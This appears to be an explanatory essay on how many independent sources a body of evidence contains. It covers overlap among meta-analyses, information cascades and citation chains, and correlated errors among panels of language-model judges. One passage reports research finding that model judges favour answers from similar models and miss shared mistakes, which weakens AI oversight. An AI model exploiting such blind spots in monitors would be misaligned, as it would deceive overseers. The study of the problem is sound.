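The first tick in each row is not a repeat, so the formula subtracts r from both the number of ticks and the number of cells. The result is the proportion of possible repeats that occur. If five reviews cover 20 distinct studies and include them 60 times in all, there are 40 repeats out of a possible 80, and the CCA is 50%. Pieper and colleagues describe a CCA of up to 5% as slight overlap, 6 to 10% as moderate, 11 to 15% as high and anything above 15% as very high.

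In a simple case, the CCA equals the average error correlation between the reviews. Suppose the 20 studies are equally precise, each appears in three reviews, and the reviews average 12 studies each. Two reviews then share six studies on average, so the correlation is 6/12, or 0.5. By the formula for equally correlated sources, the five reviews are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. This is correct because 20 distinct studies would fill 1.7 reviews of 12 studies with no overlap.

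The thresholds don't depend on the number of reviews. Under the same assumptions, three reviews with a CCA of 5% are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, but twenty reviews with the same CCA are equivalent to only 10, and the overlap counts as slight in both cases. A single figure can also hide uneven overlap. Pieper and colleagues give the example of three reviews that include the same five studies and a fourth that includes fifty others. The CCA is 6.1%, or moderate, even though three of the four reviews have identical evidence.

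Calculating the CCA for each pair of reviews would expose the three identical ones. *Procalcitonin in Medullary Thyroid Carcinoma*, an overview from October 2026, gives both pairwise and overall CCAs. It also repeats the calculation without the cells where the study came out after the review's search and so could not have been included. If 20 of the 100 cells in the earlier example were of this kind, the CCA would rise from 50% to 67%.

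Pieper and colleagues examined 60 overviews from 2009 to 2011 and found that 28 did not mention overlap and another six mentioned it without investigating it further. The median corrected covered area (CCA), a measure of overlap, was 4%, but the highest was 70%. In *Overstating the evidence* (2009), Senn found double counting in meta-analyses from leading medical journals. He considers it a more serious problem than missing studies, which have received more attention.

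### Biases that separate datasets share

These methods can correct for overlap that researchers have reported or that is detectable in the data, but not for a bias common to separate datasets. Suppose ten trials of a painkiller recruit different patients, but in every trial the patients can tell the drug from the placebo by its taste. The drug does nothing, but patients who know they have taken it report half a point less pain. If each trial has a standard error of 0.5, few will find a statistically significant effect. The pooled estimate is about half a point with a standard error of only 0.16, so the evidence for the drug looks strong.

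The covariance formula gives a correlation of zero here because nobody took part in two trials. Multilevel models and robust variance estimation do not detect the bias either, because it shifts every result by the same amount and so does not add to their scatter.

Tramèr and colleagues note that duplicates exaggerated ondansetron's effect about as much as poor blinding exaggerates treatment effects. A careful search can find the duplicates, but finding the bias in the painkiller trials would require a trial with a placebo that tastes like the drug.

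## How can many citations be traced to a few sources?

Each study in a meta-analysis reports data, but most documents that repeat a scientific claim have no data on it and cite another document instead. Following these citations back can show how many sources of data the claim rests on, and sometimes there are few or none.

### How private evidence stops entering the record

An information cascade can begin even if everyone reasons well and nobody wants to conform. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, imagine people deciding in turn whether to adopt something, such as a new crop. The crop is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private piece of evidence, which has a fixed probability of being correct, say 70%. Each also sees what everyone before them chose, but not their evidence.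 Anyone who thinks good and bad are equally likely after weighing all this tosses a coin.

The first person follows their own evidence, so others can infer that evidence from the choice. If the first person adopts the crop, a second person whose own evidence is favourable will adopt it too. If the second person's evidence is unfavourable, it cancels out the first person's, and the second person tosses a coin.

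A third person who sees two adoptions knows that the first person had favourable evidence and that the second probably did. Two adoptions occur 59.5% of the time if the crop is good and 19.5% of the time if it is bad, so the odds that it is good are about 3 to 1. If the third person's own evidence is unfavourable, the odds are divided by 7/3 and fall to 1.3 to 1, which still favours the crop. The third person therefore adopts it whatever their own evidence, and the fourth person learns nothing from that choice. The fourth person faces the same odds of 3 to 1 and also adopts, as does everyone after.

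If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. This happens 21% of the time, so the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is about 1 in 2,400. Whenever a cascade begins, the odds that it is right are the same 3 to 1, so about a quarter of cascades are wrong. Measured by the logarithm of those odds, a queue of a thousand people counts as only 1.3 independent sources. If people could see each other's evidence, a long queue would almost certainly settle on the right choice.

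The record contains even less independent evidence if the first person's evidence is slightly more reliable than everyone else's. The second person then always defers to the first, and the whole queue counts as one source. But Bikhchandani and colleagues also show that cascades are fragile. Even a public report slightly weaker than one person's private evidence can make the next person rely on their own evidence again.

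Unlike the people in the queue, scientists can read the evidence behind earlier papers. Their citations offer some clues about whether they have done so.

### A belief about a muscle disease

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the claim that muscle fibres in patients with sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce beta amyloid and are damaged by it. Beta amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg searched 766 papers and found 242 that discussed whether beta amyloid or two related molecules were abnormally present in these fibres. These 242 papers cited one another 675 times on this point.

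Greenberg classed each paper as primary data if it reported experiments on whether the molecules were present in patients' muscle. The other classes were reviews of myositis, experiments on animals or cell cultures, and everything else. Greenberg also classed each citation by its accompanying statement, and found 636 that supported the claim, 18 that were neutral and 21 that were critical. A second investigator checked the text and citations of 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data.

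Four of the most influential papers had data that supported the claim. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted it. Three of these, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. Twenty-eight patients had no affected muscle fibres, and the other seven had at most five, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres.

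The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, and the six critical ones 6%. Greenberg calls this citation bias and argues that it was directed against the findings, not the people who reported them. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones. One of those two was never cited by the laboratory's researchers, although they made 104 citations to other papers with primary data.

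The belief also spread through amplification, which means citing papers that contain no data on the claim. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold, while chains of supportive citations increased 777-fold, to 220,553. Chains multiply this quickly because a paper that cites a review is linked to everything the review cites. One review was part of 63% of all chains, and 95% included at least one of four reviews by a single research group, compared with 8% for four papers picked at random. The number of chains is a very poor measure of support, since thousands of them can lead to the same experiment.

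Greenberg's third category is invention, in which a claim comes to be treated as fact through citation, though no data established it. In 27 papers, authors stated that beta amyloid accumulates before other abnormalities appear and supported this with 37 citations. Nine of these citations were to papers that did not discuss the order of events. One paper presented the sequence as fact and cited a study whose authors had suggested only that the deposits "may represent early changes".

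Other authors changed the meaning of a result. One study found neither beta amyloid nor the protein it forms from in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three papers cited this study as confirming the claim, and over the next ten years those citations grew into 7,848 chains of supportive citations. Similar distortions appeared in eight of nine successful grant proposals that Greenberg obtained from the US National Institutes of Health.

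To test how much citation bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six critical papers then ranked among the network's authorities. Selective citation was therefore enough to explain why only supportive papers had been authorities, though Greenberg did no experiments to test whether the claim is true.

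Greenberg suggests that the belief may have been an information cascade. In the queue model, everyone sees every earlier choice, but many authors may never have seen the critical papers, which no review article mentioned. This difference could explain why the belief survived for over a decade after contrary data came out, even though a cascade in the model would have been easy to break.

### Chains that end without data

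The myositis claim at least had some data behind it. Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, traced two claims that often appear in the opening lines of papers about water: that irrigated farming produces 40% of the world's crops, and that it accounts for 70% of freshwater withdrawals.

They searched a database for documents with the relevant words close together and discarded those that made neither claim. They recorded the sources that each remaining document cited for the figure, added those sources to the collection and examined them in the same way. The final network had 764 documents and 660 citations for the food figure, and 2,926 documents and 2,803 citations for the water figure.

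Puy and colleagues then followed the citations to their end points, which are documents that cite nothing further for the figure. About 30% of the documents in each network were end points. Only about 1.5% of these provided supporting data, although their number could give the impression that hundreds of sources had independently confirmed the figures. Most of the other end points either stated the figure without a source or did not contain it. For instance, at least six documents cite a 2014 United Nations report for the 40% figure, but the report does not contain that figure.

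In the food network, 40% of citation paths led to documents that did not contain the claim, and another 40% to documents that made it without a source or data. In the water network, both shares were 30%. Puy and colleagues add these up to conclude that 80% of paths in the food network and 60% in the water network lead to no evidence. But the formulas in their methods section count documents with at least one path to such an end point, not paths. A document whose citations lead to both kinds of end point counts twice, and it may also have a path that leads to data. The totals may therefore be too high. However, 11% of paths led to documents the researchers could not obtain, some of which may also lack data.

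The most cited source for both figures was Aquastat, a database run by the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization. Its data on irrigated grain cover only 47 countries, none in Europe or the Americas, and most of the values were carried over from earlier years rather than measured.

A badly sourced figure can still be roughly right. When Puy and colleagues recalculated both figures from the available data, 95% of their simulations put irrigation's share of water withdrawals between 70% and 85%, so 70% is plausible but at the low end. The 40% figure had less support, since the irrigated share of wheat and maize ranged from 18% to 50% and was below 40% in 80% of simulations.

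Unlike in the myositis papers, copying also did not consistently make the claims sound more certain. A hedged statement such as "up to 40%" became definite in 9% of paths, but a definite statement became hedged in about 8%.

### When one group dominates

*Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017) examines a more balanced dispute over whether chlorinated pools contribute to childhood asthma. The 36 articles it covers contain 191 of the 570 citations that were possible given their publication dates. Comparing actual with possible citations is a fairer test than Greenberg's count of citations received, because older papers have had more opportunities to be cited.

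The evidence of citation bias was weak. Articles that linked swimming to asthma had 1.8 times the odds of being cited, but this result depended on the statistical test. Authors favoured their own work. They made 64% of the possible citations to articles that shared an author with their own, and 28% of the possible citations to other articles. Five of the six most cited researchers belonged to one group. That group produced 11 of the 16 articles that supported the link, so the 16 articles came from at most six groups.

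### Turning a network into a number

One way to summarise such a network is to borrow a formula that ecologists use to measure diversity. First, follow every chain of citations that supports a claim to its end point. Then work out each end point's share of the chains, square the shares, add them up and divide 1 by the total:

effective number of end points = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²)

Suppose that 70% of citation chains end at one experiment, 20% at a second and 10% at a third. The squares of these shares add up to 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, so the effective number of end points is 1/0.54, or about 1.9. If each experiment had a third of the chains, the effective number would be 3. This is the formula for the participation ratio, with shares in place of eigenvalues.

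This number has a precise meaning when the end points are independent, equally accurate estimates and a reader weights each by its share of the chains. If each estimate has variance σ², the weighted average has variance 0.54σ², the same as for 1.9 independent sources. A reader who looks up the three experiments can weight them equally instead, which reduces the variance to σ²/3.

*A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* (Leng, 2018) provides real counts for the formula. It examined 62 reviews, published between 1969 and 1984, that cited at least one of four randomised trials of fat-controlled diets in patients with heart disease. The trials received 57, 32, 17 and 15 citations, which gives an effective number of 3.1, not far below the maximum of 4. But only the most cited trial, the Oslo trial, had favourable results, and 23 of the 28 reviews that supported the diets cited no other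 trial, so the effective number for those 23 reviews is 1. The effective number is therefore worth calculating separately for each side of a dispute.

The result also depends on what counts as an end point. If a hundred chains lead to a hundred reports that all state a figure without data, the formula gives 100, although there is no evidence. Many end points in the irrigation networks lack data in this way. A sensible analysis would count only end points with data and report separately what share of the chains reach them.

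End points with a common origin should count as one. Leng counted four publications of the Oslo trial as one so that duplicate reports would not inflate the total. Merging papers by laboratory would leave the myositis claim with a single supportive end point.

Counting chains also gives a few much-cited reviews great influence. An alternative is to give each citing paper one vote, split among the end points its citations lead to. A paper that cites ten reviews of the same experiment would then add one vote for that experiment instead of ten or more chains.

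### What citation networks miss

Citations record only the dependence that authors declare. Treasure (2014), in *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, describes a citation network built from 51 studies of patients who had surgery to remove bowel cancer that had spread to the lungs. Fourteen of the studies cite a 1944 lecture on chest surgery that contains a single relevant case report. The lecture's title does not suggest the topic, and a literature search would not have found it, so Treasure concludes that authors must have passed the reference on to each other. Yet in the network, each of the fourteen studies appears to have drawn on the lecture directly. Detecting undeclared copying requires other methods, such as looking for shared errors.

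A shared method can be just as hard to see. Each of the 51 studies had its own data, so each could count as an end point. But they had no control groups, and surgeons had chosen patients who were likely to live longer anyway, so the studies could all overstate the benefit of surgery for the same reason. A small comparative study that questioned the benefit received only two citations.

A claim with a low effective number of sources may still be right, because the common source may be sound. In the swimming-pool network, studies of at least 2,000 children had nearly six times the odds of being cited as those with fewer than 200, so some of the concentration of citations probably reflected study quality.

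Classifying citations also takes judgment, and Greenberg acknowledges that people may reasonably interpret the same text differently. In *The backbone of science*, Jeong, Marinelli and colleagues (2026) had a language model pick out the references that had provided a paper's key ideas or methods. It kept 16% to 27% of citations, depending on the field. When they repeated this with a similar prompt, only about 30% of the references selected by either prompt were selected by both. Yet the total number of citations each paper received under one prompt correlated strongly with its total under the other (0.86 to 0.94). The overall concentration of a network may therefore be more reliable than the classification of any single citation.

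### Do language models concentrate citations further?

Researchers increasingly use language models to suggest references, which could direct more citations to the same papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined ten models and found that the real papers each model suggested had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for papers in the same fields. This comparison exaggerates the models' effect because human authors also cite popular papers more often than obscure ones.

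In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the references chosen by models and human authors. They took 1,746 papers from language-processing conferences, hid each sentence that contained citations, and asked six models to write a replacement with the same number of references. The models tended to choose older papers than the human authors did, and usually more popular ones. The difference in popularity was largest for references that support a claim, where some models chose papers with about four times as many citations.

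The models' citations were also less likely to criticise the cited work or contrast with it: 11% to 17% did so, compared with 19% of the human citations. Giving one model web search made little difference. The myositis literature lacked critical citations, so this tendency could make such a belief harder to correct.

The models' choices were less narrow in another respect. Human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of cases, compared with less than 2% for the models. This could weaken the influence of a close-knit group like the one in the swimming-pool dispute.

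Popularity does not fully explain why models choose the same papers. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models from three companies random selections of 30 papers from a pool of 120 and let them cite up to ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers invented the authors' names, shuffled the publication years and hid the citation counts. Each model still repeatedly cited the same papers. The sums of squared citation shares give an effective number of 64 to 83 cited papers, compared with 110 for random choices.

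Eight human experts who did 53 of the same 120 tasks showed no detectable shared preference, although one of them did most of those tasks. Alemohammad and colleagues estimate that any preference the experts had was at most 7.5% as strong as the average model's. The experiment covered only one research topic. Without the experiment's limit on citations, the models cited most of the papers they saw, and their choices were indistinguishable from random ones.

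Combining models from different companies only modestly reduced the excess overlap between reference lists, because the models' preferences had an average correlation of at least 0.65. An equal mixture of all eleven models removed 28% of the excess, and even the best mixture left more than half of it.

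## How many independent votes does a panel of language models contain?

Developers often have several language models grade the same answer or label the same text, then take a majority vote. They hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes, as Condorcet's jurors would. But the models may share training data, training methods and blind spots. When researchers know the right answers, they can measure how often the models err together.

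### Wrong answers in common

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It uses data from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. On HELM, where questions have three wrong options, models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

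Models from the same developer coincided more often (by 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM), as did models with the same base architecture (by 8 points on Hugging Face). More accurate models also coincided more often. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average coincided about 13 points more often than two average models. Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

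This measure does not include how often two models are wrong together, so it cannot be used as ρ in the effective-number formula. It can also overstate dependence, because even independent models will often choose the same wrong option if one is especially plausible.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that covers all questions and corrects for accuracy:

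similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. For example, if two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions and were independent in this way, they would both be right on 49% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 3%, so expected agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. For two equally accurate models that give definite answers to yes-or-no questions, this measure equals the error correlation ρ.

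Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

Similarity between models also distorts grading. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. Even after controlling for accuracy, the researchers found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A judge that shares a model's mistake will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found the same on HELM, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves.

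### Similar answers to open questions

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar models' responses are when a request has no single correct answer. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses per model to each request. To score the similarity of any two responses, they used another model to convert each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight models on average. That number would be one if each model gave distinctive answers, and about 22 if the models were interchangeable.

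Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request will resemble each other. In their tests, pairs of responses that expressed different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the objection explains only part of the similarity. But without people's responses to the same requests, nobody can say whether the models are unusually alike.

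The metaphor example is partly right. Jiang and colleagues describe two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver", but when Schaeffer and colleagues examined responses from 43 of the original models, 90% compared time to a river and only 3% to weaving. A user who asks many models for ideas may therefore get the same idea from most of them. These percentages don't measure how often the models would be wrong together on a question of fact.

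### Nine judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, by Guneet Kohli, measures a panel's errors directly. Nine models from seven families classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, a task called natural language inference. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The sample contained equal numbers of pairs with low, medium and high disagreement among these people.

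The judges erred on 28% to 36% of items. Their error correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Five judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to 1.96 independent judges, and no panel, however large, could exceed 2.6.

To measure how much this dependence lowers the majority's accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel of independent judges. Kohli first recorded how often each real judge gave each label when a given label was correct, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. The simulation then drew each judge's vote from these frequencies, independently of the others, and repeated this 10,000 times per item. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real one. The simulated judges were as accurate as the real ones and also did worse on contested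 items, so neither individual accuracy nor the difficulty of contested items can explain the gap of 22 percentage points.

The panel was unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of them (90.9%). Nine independent judges of this quality would be right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed. Two independent judges with the panel's average accuracy (68%) would be right about 90% of the time when they agreed, assuming their errors fell evenly on the two wrong labels. Unanimity among the panel's nine models was therefore about as informative as agreement between two independent judges.

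Kohli also tried to recover the lost accuracy by combining the votes differently. One method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone. Another weights judges by their accuracy on items with known answers. Across four datasets, these methods closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the real and simulated panels. Weights based on the error correlations closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another. Forecasters have had similar trouble when using estimated correlations to set weights.

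The panel's best judge was right on 71.8% of items, almost as often as the majority. On the other three datasets, the best judge beat the majority by 2.5 to 6.5 points. This comparison favors the single judge, because someone without the answers would not know which judge was best. The majority still beat the average judge by about 4 points.

The effective number hardly changed when Kohli reworded the prompt, reordered the labels or made the models' answers more random. It fell to 1.94 when the models reasoned step by step. It was 2.35 on a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI) and 2.48 on AlphaNLI, where judges choose the more likely of two explanations for what happened between two events.

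For comparison, Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing at random from the hundred human labels for each item. These panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent people, about twice as many as the panels of models. But the most common human label was counted as the right answer. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading became the correct answer, and any model that read the sentence properly was marked wrong. This scoring may therefore overstate how independent people are.

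### Three sizes for one panel

A larger panel of newer models did not contain more independent votes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 1,000 items from each of the same three datasets to 32 models from ten companies. With each answer scored as right or wrong, the panel contained 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine models. The implied average correlation between models was 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for Kohli's panel.

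Li and colleagues argue that counting errors discards information when people disagree. Suppose 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third. A model that chooses the second label and one that chooses the third are both counted as wrong, even though they differ from human opinion in different ways. The researchers therefore also used two methods to compare the panel's votes with the full distribution of human labels.

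The first comparison measures how closely the panel's vote shares match the human shares. In the example, one randomly chosen person's label has an expected squared error of 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), or 0.54, and the average of m people's labels has an expected squared error of 0.54/m. If all 32 models choose the most common label, their squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.26. The panel then matches human opinion as well as 0.54/0.26, or 2.1, random people would. The number is low because the panel doesn't reproduce the disagreement among people, even though it always chooses the most common label. By this measure, the real panel was equivalent to 2.3 to 3.8 people.

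The other comparison measures how varied the models' departures from human opinion are. Li and colleagues calculated a participation ratio from these departures and found that 4.2 to 6.5 random human labels per item would give the same ratio.

| Measure for the same 32 models | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, counting right and wrong answers | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Participation ratio of the same right and wrong answers | 3.54 | 4.38 | 3.79 |
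| People needed to match human opinion equally well | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| People needed for equally varied departures | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

(MNLI is the dataset behind Kohli's main result.)

The second row shows that much of the difference comes from the formula alone, because the participation ratio also counts directions in which errors cancel. It doesn't account for how far each model is from human opinion either, so a model that is far off in an unusual direction can raise the ratio while making the panel's average worse.

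The right measure depends on how the panel is used. Errors are the relevant measure for deciding how far to trust a majority label, and by that measure 32 models count as about two. The match with human opinion is more relevant when models are used to predict how people's opinions divide. The highest figures describe variety and are not a number of votes.

### Contested labels and hard questions

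Some of the errors in these studies may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 items, and on 22 of these, no label had the support of half the human annotators. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer. If all the models give the same defensible minority answer, the calculation counts it as a shared error.

However, contested labels do not account for most of the dependence. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli's panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli also tested the judges on the RewardBench benchmark, where they choose the better of two responses and the correct choice does not depend on a vote. The panel was right 93% of the time but was equivalent to only 1.99 independent votes.

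Models could also err together because some questions are hard for everyone. To test this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, which kept the effect of difficulty but broke any other link between the judges. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Kohli attributes 7% of the gap between the real and simulated panels to difficulty when items are divided into three levels, and 13.5% when they are divided into ten.

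Human disagreement is an imperfect guide to which questions are hard for models, so these figures probably understate the role of difficulty. But for someone deciding how far to trust a verdict, the cause of a wrong majority matters only if they can tell which questions are hard. If they can't, the majority misleads them just as much whether it was wrong because of difficulty or shared training data.

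### Other tasks and newer models

Dependence also occurs in tasks other than language inference. Li and colleagues tested a somewhat different panel of 32 models on online comments that people had rated as toxic or not, and the panel was worth 1.7 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports 2.6 votes for 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked product descriptions, though that panel did outperform each of its members.

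Correlations are higher still when models estimate quantities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, whereas the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because every good forecaster misses in the same direction when an event with a 70% chance fails to happen. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.83 for small models that made rough estimates of quantities. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them hardly changed the models' shared errors.

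More recent models appear to be less independent of one another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. Five small open-weight models, each used with two prompts, had an average correlation of 0.21, and their ten votes were worth 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 92% of the pairs they judged, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth only 1.4.

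The table compares these panels and, because they differ in size, includes each panel's ceiling, 1/ρ. Figures that a study does not state are calculated from the formula.

| Source | Panel | Task | Average ρ | Effective votes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 models | Language inference | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 | 2.6–3.0 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 models | Choosing a response | 0.44 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
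| Li and colleagues | 32 models | Language inference | 0.43–0.49 | 2.0–2.2 | 2.0–2.3 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 models | Toxic comments | 0.58 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 model–prompt combinations | Product data | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 15 small models | Rough estimates | 0.64–0.83 | 1.2–1.5 | 1.2–1.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 models | Forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
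| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small models, 2 prompts each | Choosing a response | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 frontier models | Choosing a response | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

A panel with few effective votes can still be accurate. The three frontier models reached a correct majority 93% of the time. The five small models, using one prompt each, were worth twice as many effective votes but were right only 71% of the time. Each effective vote represents an independent judge as accurate as the panel's own members, so the number of votes cannot be used to rank panels when one has more accurate members than another.

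The figure for the frontier models may also exaggerate their dependence, because wrong labels account for a larger share of judges' apparent errors as the judges improve. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, and two judges independently make real mistakes on 3.3% of the pairs. Both will appear 92% accurate, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.56, because a wrong label usually makes both look mistaken. The same labels would produce a correlation of only about 0.12 between one of these judges and a judge that appears 66% accurate. Hossain and colleagues measured 0.56 among the three frontier models and 0.07 between frontier and small models, so wrong labels alone could produce roughly this pattern.

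They did test the effect of label errors by randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels, which raised the correlation only from 0.21 to 0.23. But they ran this test on the small models, whose own mistakes far outnumber any label errors. Kohli avoided the version of RewardBench that they used because language models had helped produce some of its labels.

Their control for difficulty has a similar weakness. On RewardBench, adjusting for how hard the small models found each pair barely changed the correlation among frontier models. But the two groups' errors are nearly unrelated, so the small models' failures are a poor measure of which pairs are hard for frontier models.

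The same problem affects the finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. As models improve, wrong labels make up a growing share of their apparent errors, and two models that both give the true answer to a mislabeled item appear to share a mistake. This could explain part of the trend that Kim, Goel and their colleagues report. To settle how dependent the best models are, someone would have to check by hand the items they all appear to get wrong.

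### Choosing a more independent panel

The ceilings assume that new members would be as correlated with the panel as existing members are with each other. On this assumption, Li and colleagues calculate that their 32 models already match human opinion 94% to 96% as well as an unlimited number would. They note that the ceilings do not apply to a differently chosen panel.

Hossain and colleagues' results show how the assumption of equal correlation can fail. Six frontier models, including three versions of Gemini, had an average correlation of 0.44 and were worth 1.9 independent votes. Five more models with the same correlation would have raised this only to 2.0, and no number of them could have raised it above 2.3. Adding the five small models raised it to 3.8. The majority's accuracy rose from 90% to 91.5%, still below the 93% that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved without the other models. On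 a second dataset, where the frontier models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better than any other panel.

Choosing models from different companies is a less reliable method. In *SynthAVE*, correlations averaged 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, but Kohli found a smaller gap, with averages of about 0.44 and 0.39. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's data each combined models from different companies. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

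Measuring the correlations and replacing redundant members may work better. Li and colleagues began with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and tried every panel that differed by one or two members. Among the panels that were more accurate than the original, they chose the one whose members departed from human opinion in the most varied ways. Across both panel sizes and four datasets, accuracy rose in all eight cases, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and the measure of variety rose by 25% to 56%. On SNLI, for example, the best panel of five included the models ranked 30th and 32nd for accuracy instead of those ranked first and fourth. The weaker models corrected errors that the strong models shared. The chosen panels also matched human opinion more closely.

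The gains in accuracy are less certain than the gains in variety. Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same items, and each search covered several thousand candidate panels, so some would look better by luck. An improvement of 0.1 percentage points is one item in a thousand. When they repeated the search on the full language-inference datasets, with six of the models replaced, variety still rose by 24% to 48%, but accuracy rose by only 0.03 to 0.26 points.

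A separate search used half of the items to find the most varied panel of any size and the other half to score it. Compared with all 32 models, the typical gain in variety was equivalent to about 0.7 people on MNLI and SNLI but almost nothing on AlphaNLI. Even these gains may be overestimated, because the second half also determined the panel's size.

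## What does agreement show when many AI agents analyse the same data?

Language models can act as agents that take a dataset and a hypothesis, write and run the code for an analysis, and report an estimate. Running a hundred of them is cheap, but they all share one dataset, whereas a replication normally collects new data. Agreement among most of them is therefore different from a hundred research teams replicating a finding, though it may look similar.

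Social scientists have tested this by giving the same data to many teams of human analysts. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which 29 teams used the same records to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In a later study, 73 teams analysed the same question about immigration policy, and their estimates also varied widely. For *Nonstandard Errors* (2024), Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues asked 164 teams to test six hypotheses about a European futures market on the same data. The estimates differed between teams about as much as sampling error alone would make them differ between datasets. This spread measures how much a result depends on the analyst's choices, such as which outliers to remove, but not how far the teams' average is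 from the truth.

### Three parts of an analyst's error

Suppose that each analyst's estimate is the sum of four terms:

truth + sampling error + common choice + individual choice

Sampling error arises because the dataset happens to differ from the population it came from. Everyone who uses the dataset shares this error, just as studies with exactly the same participants would. Common-choice error comes from whatever all the analysts do alike, such as overlooking the same confounding factor. Individual-choice error comes from the decisions on which they differ.

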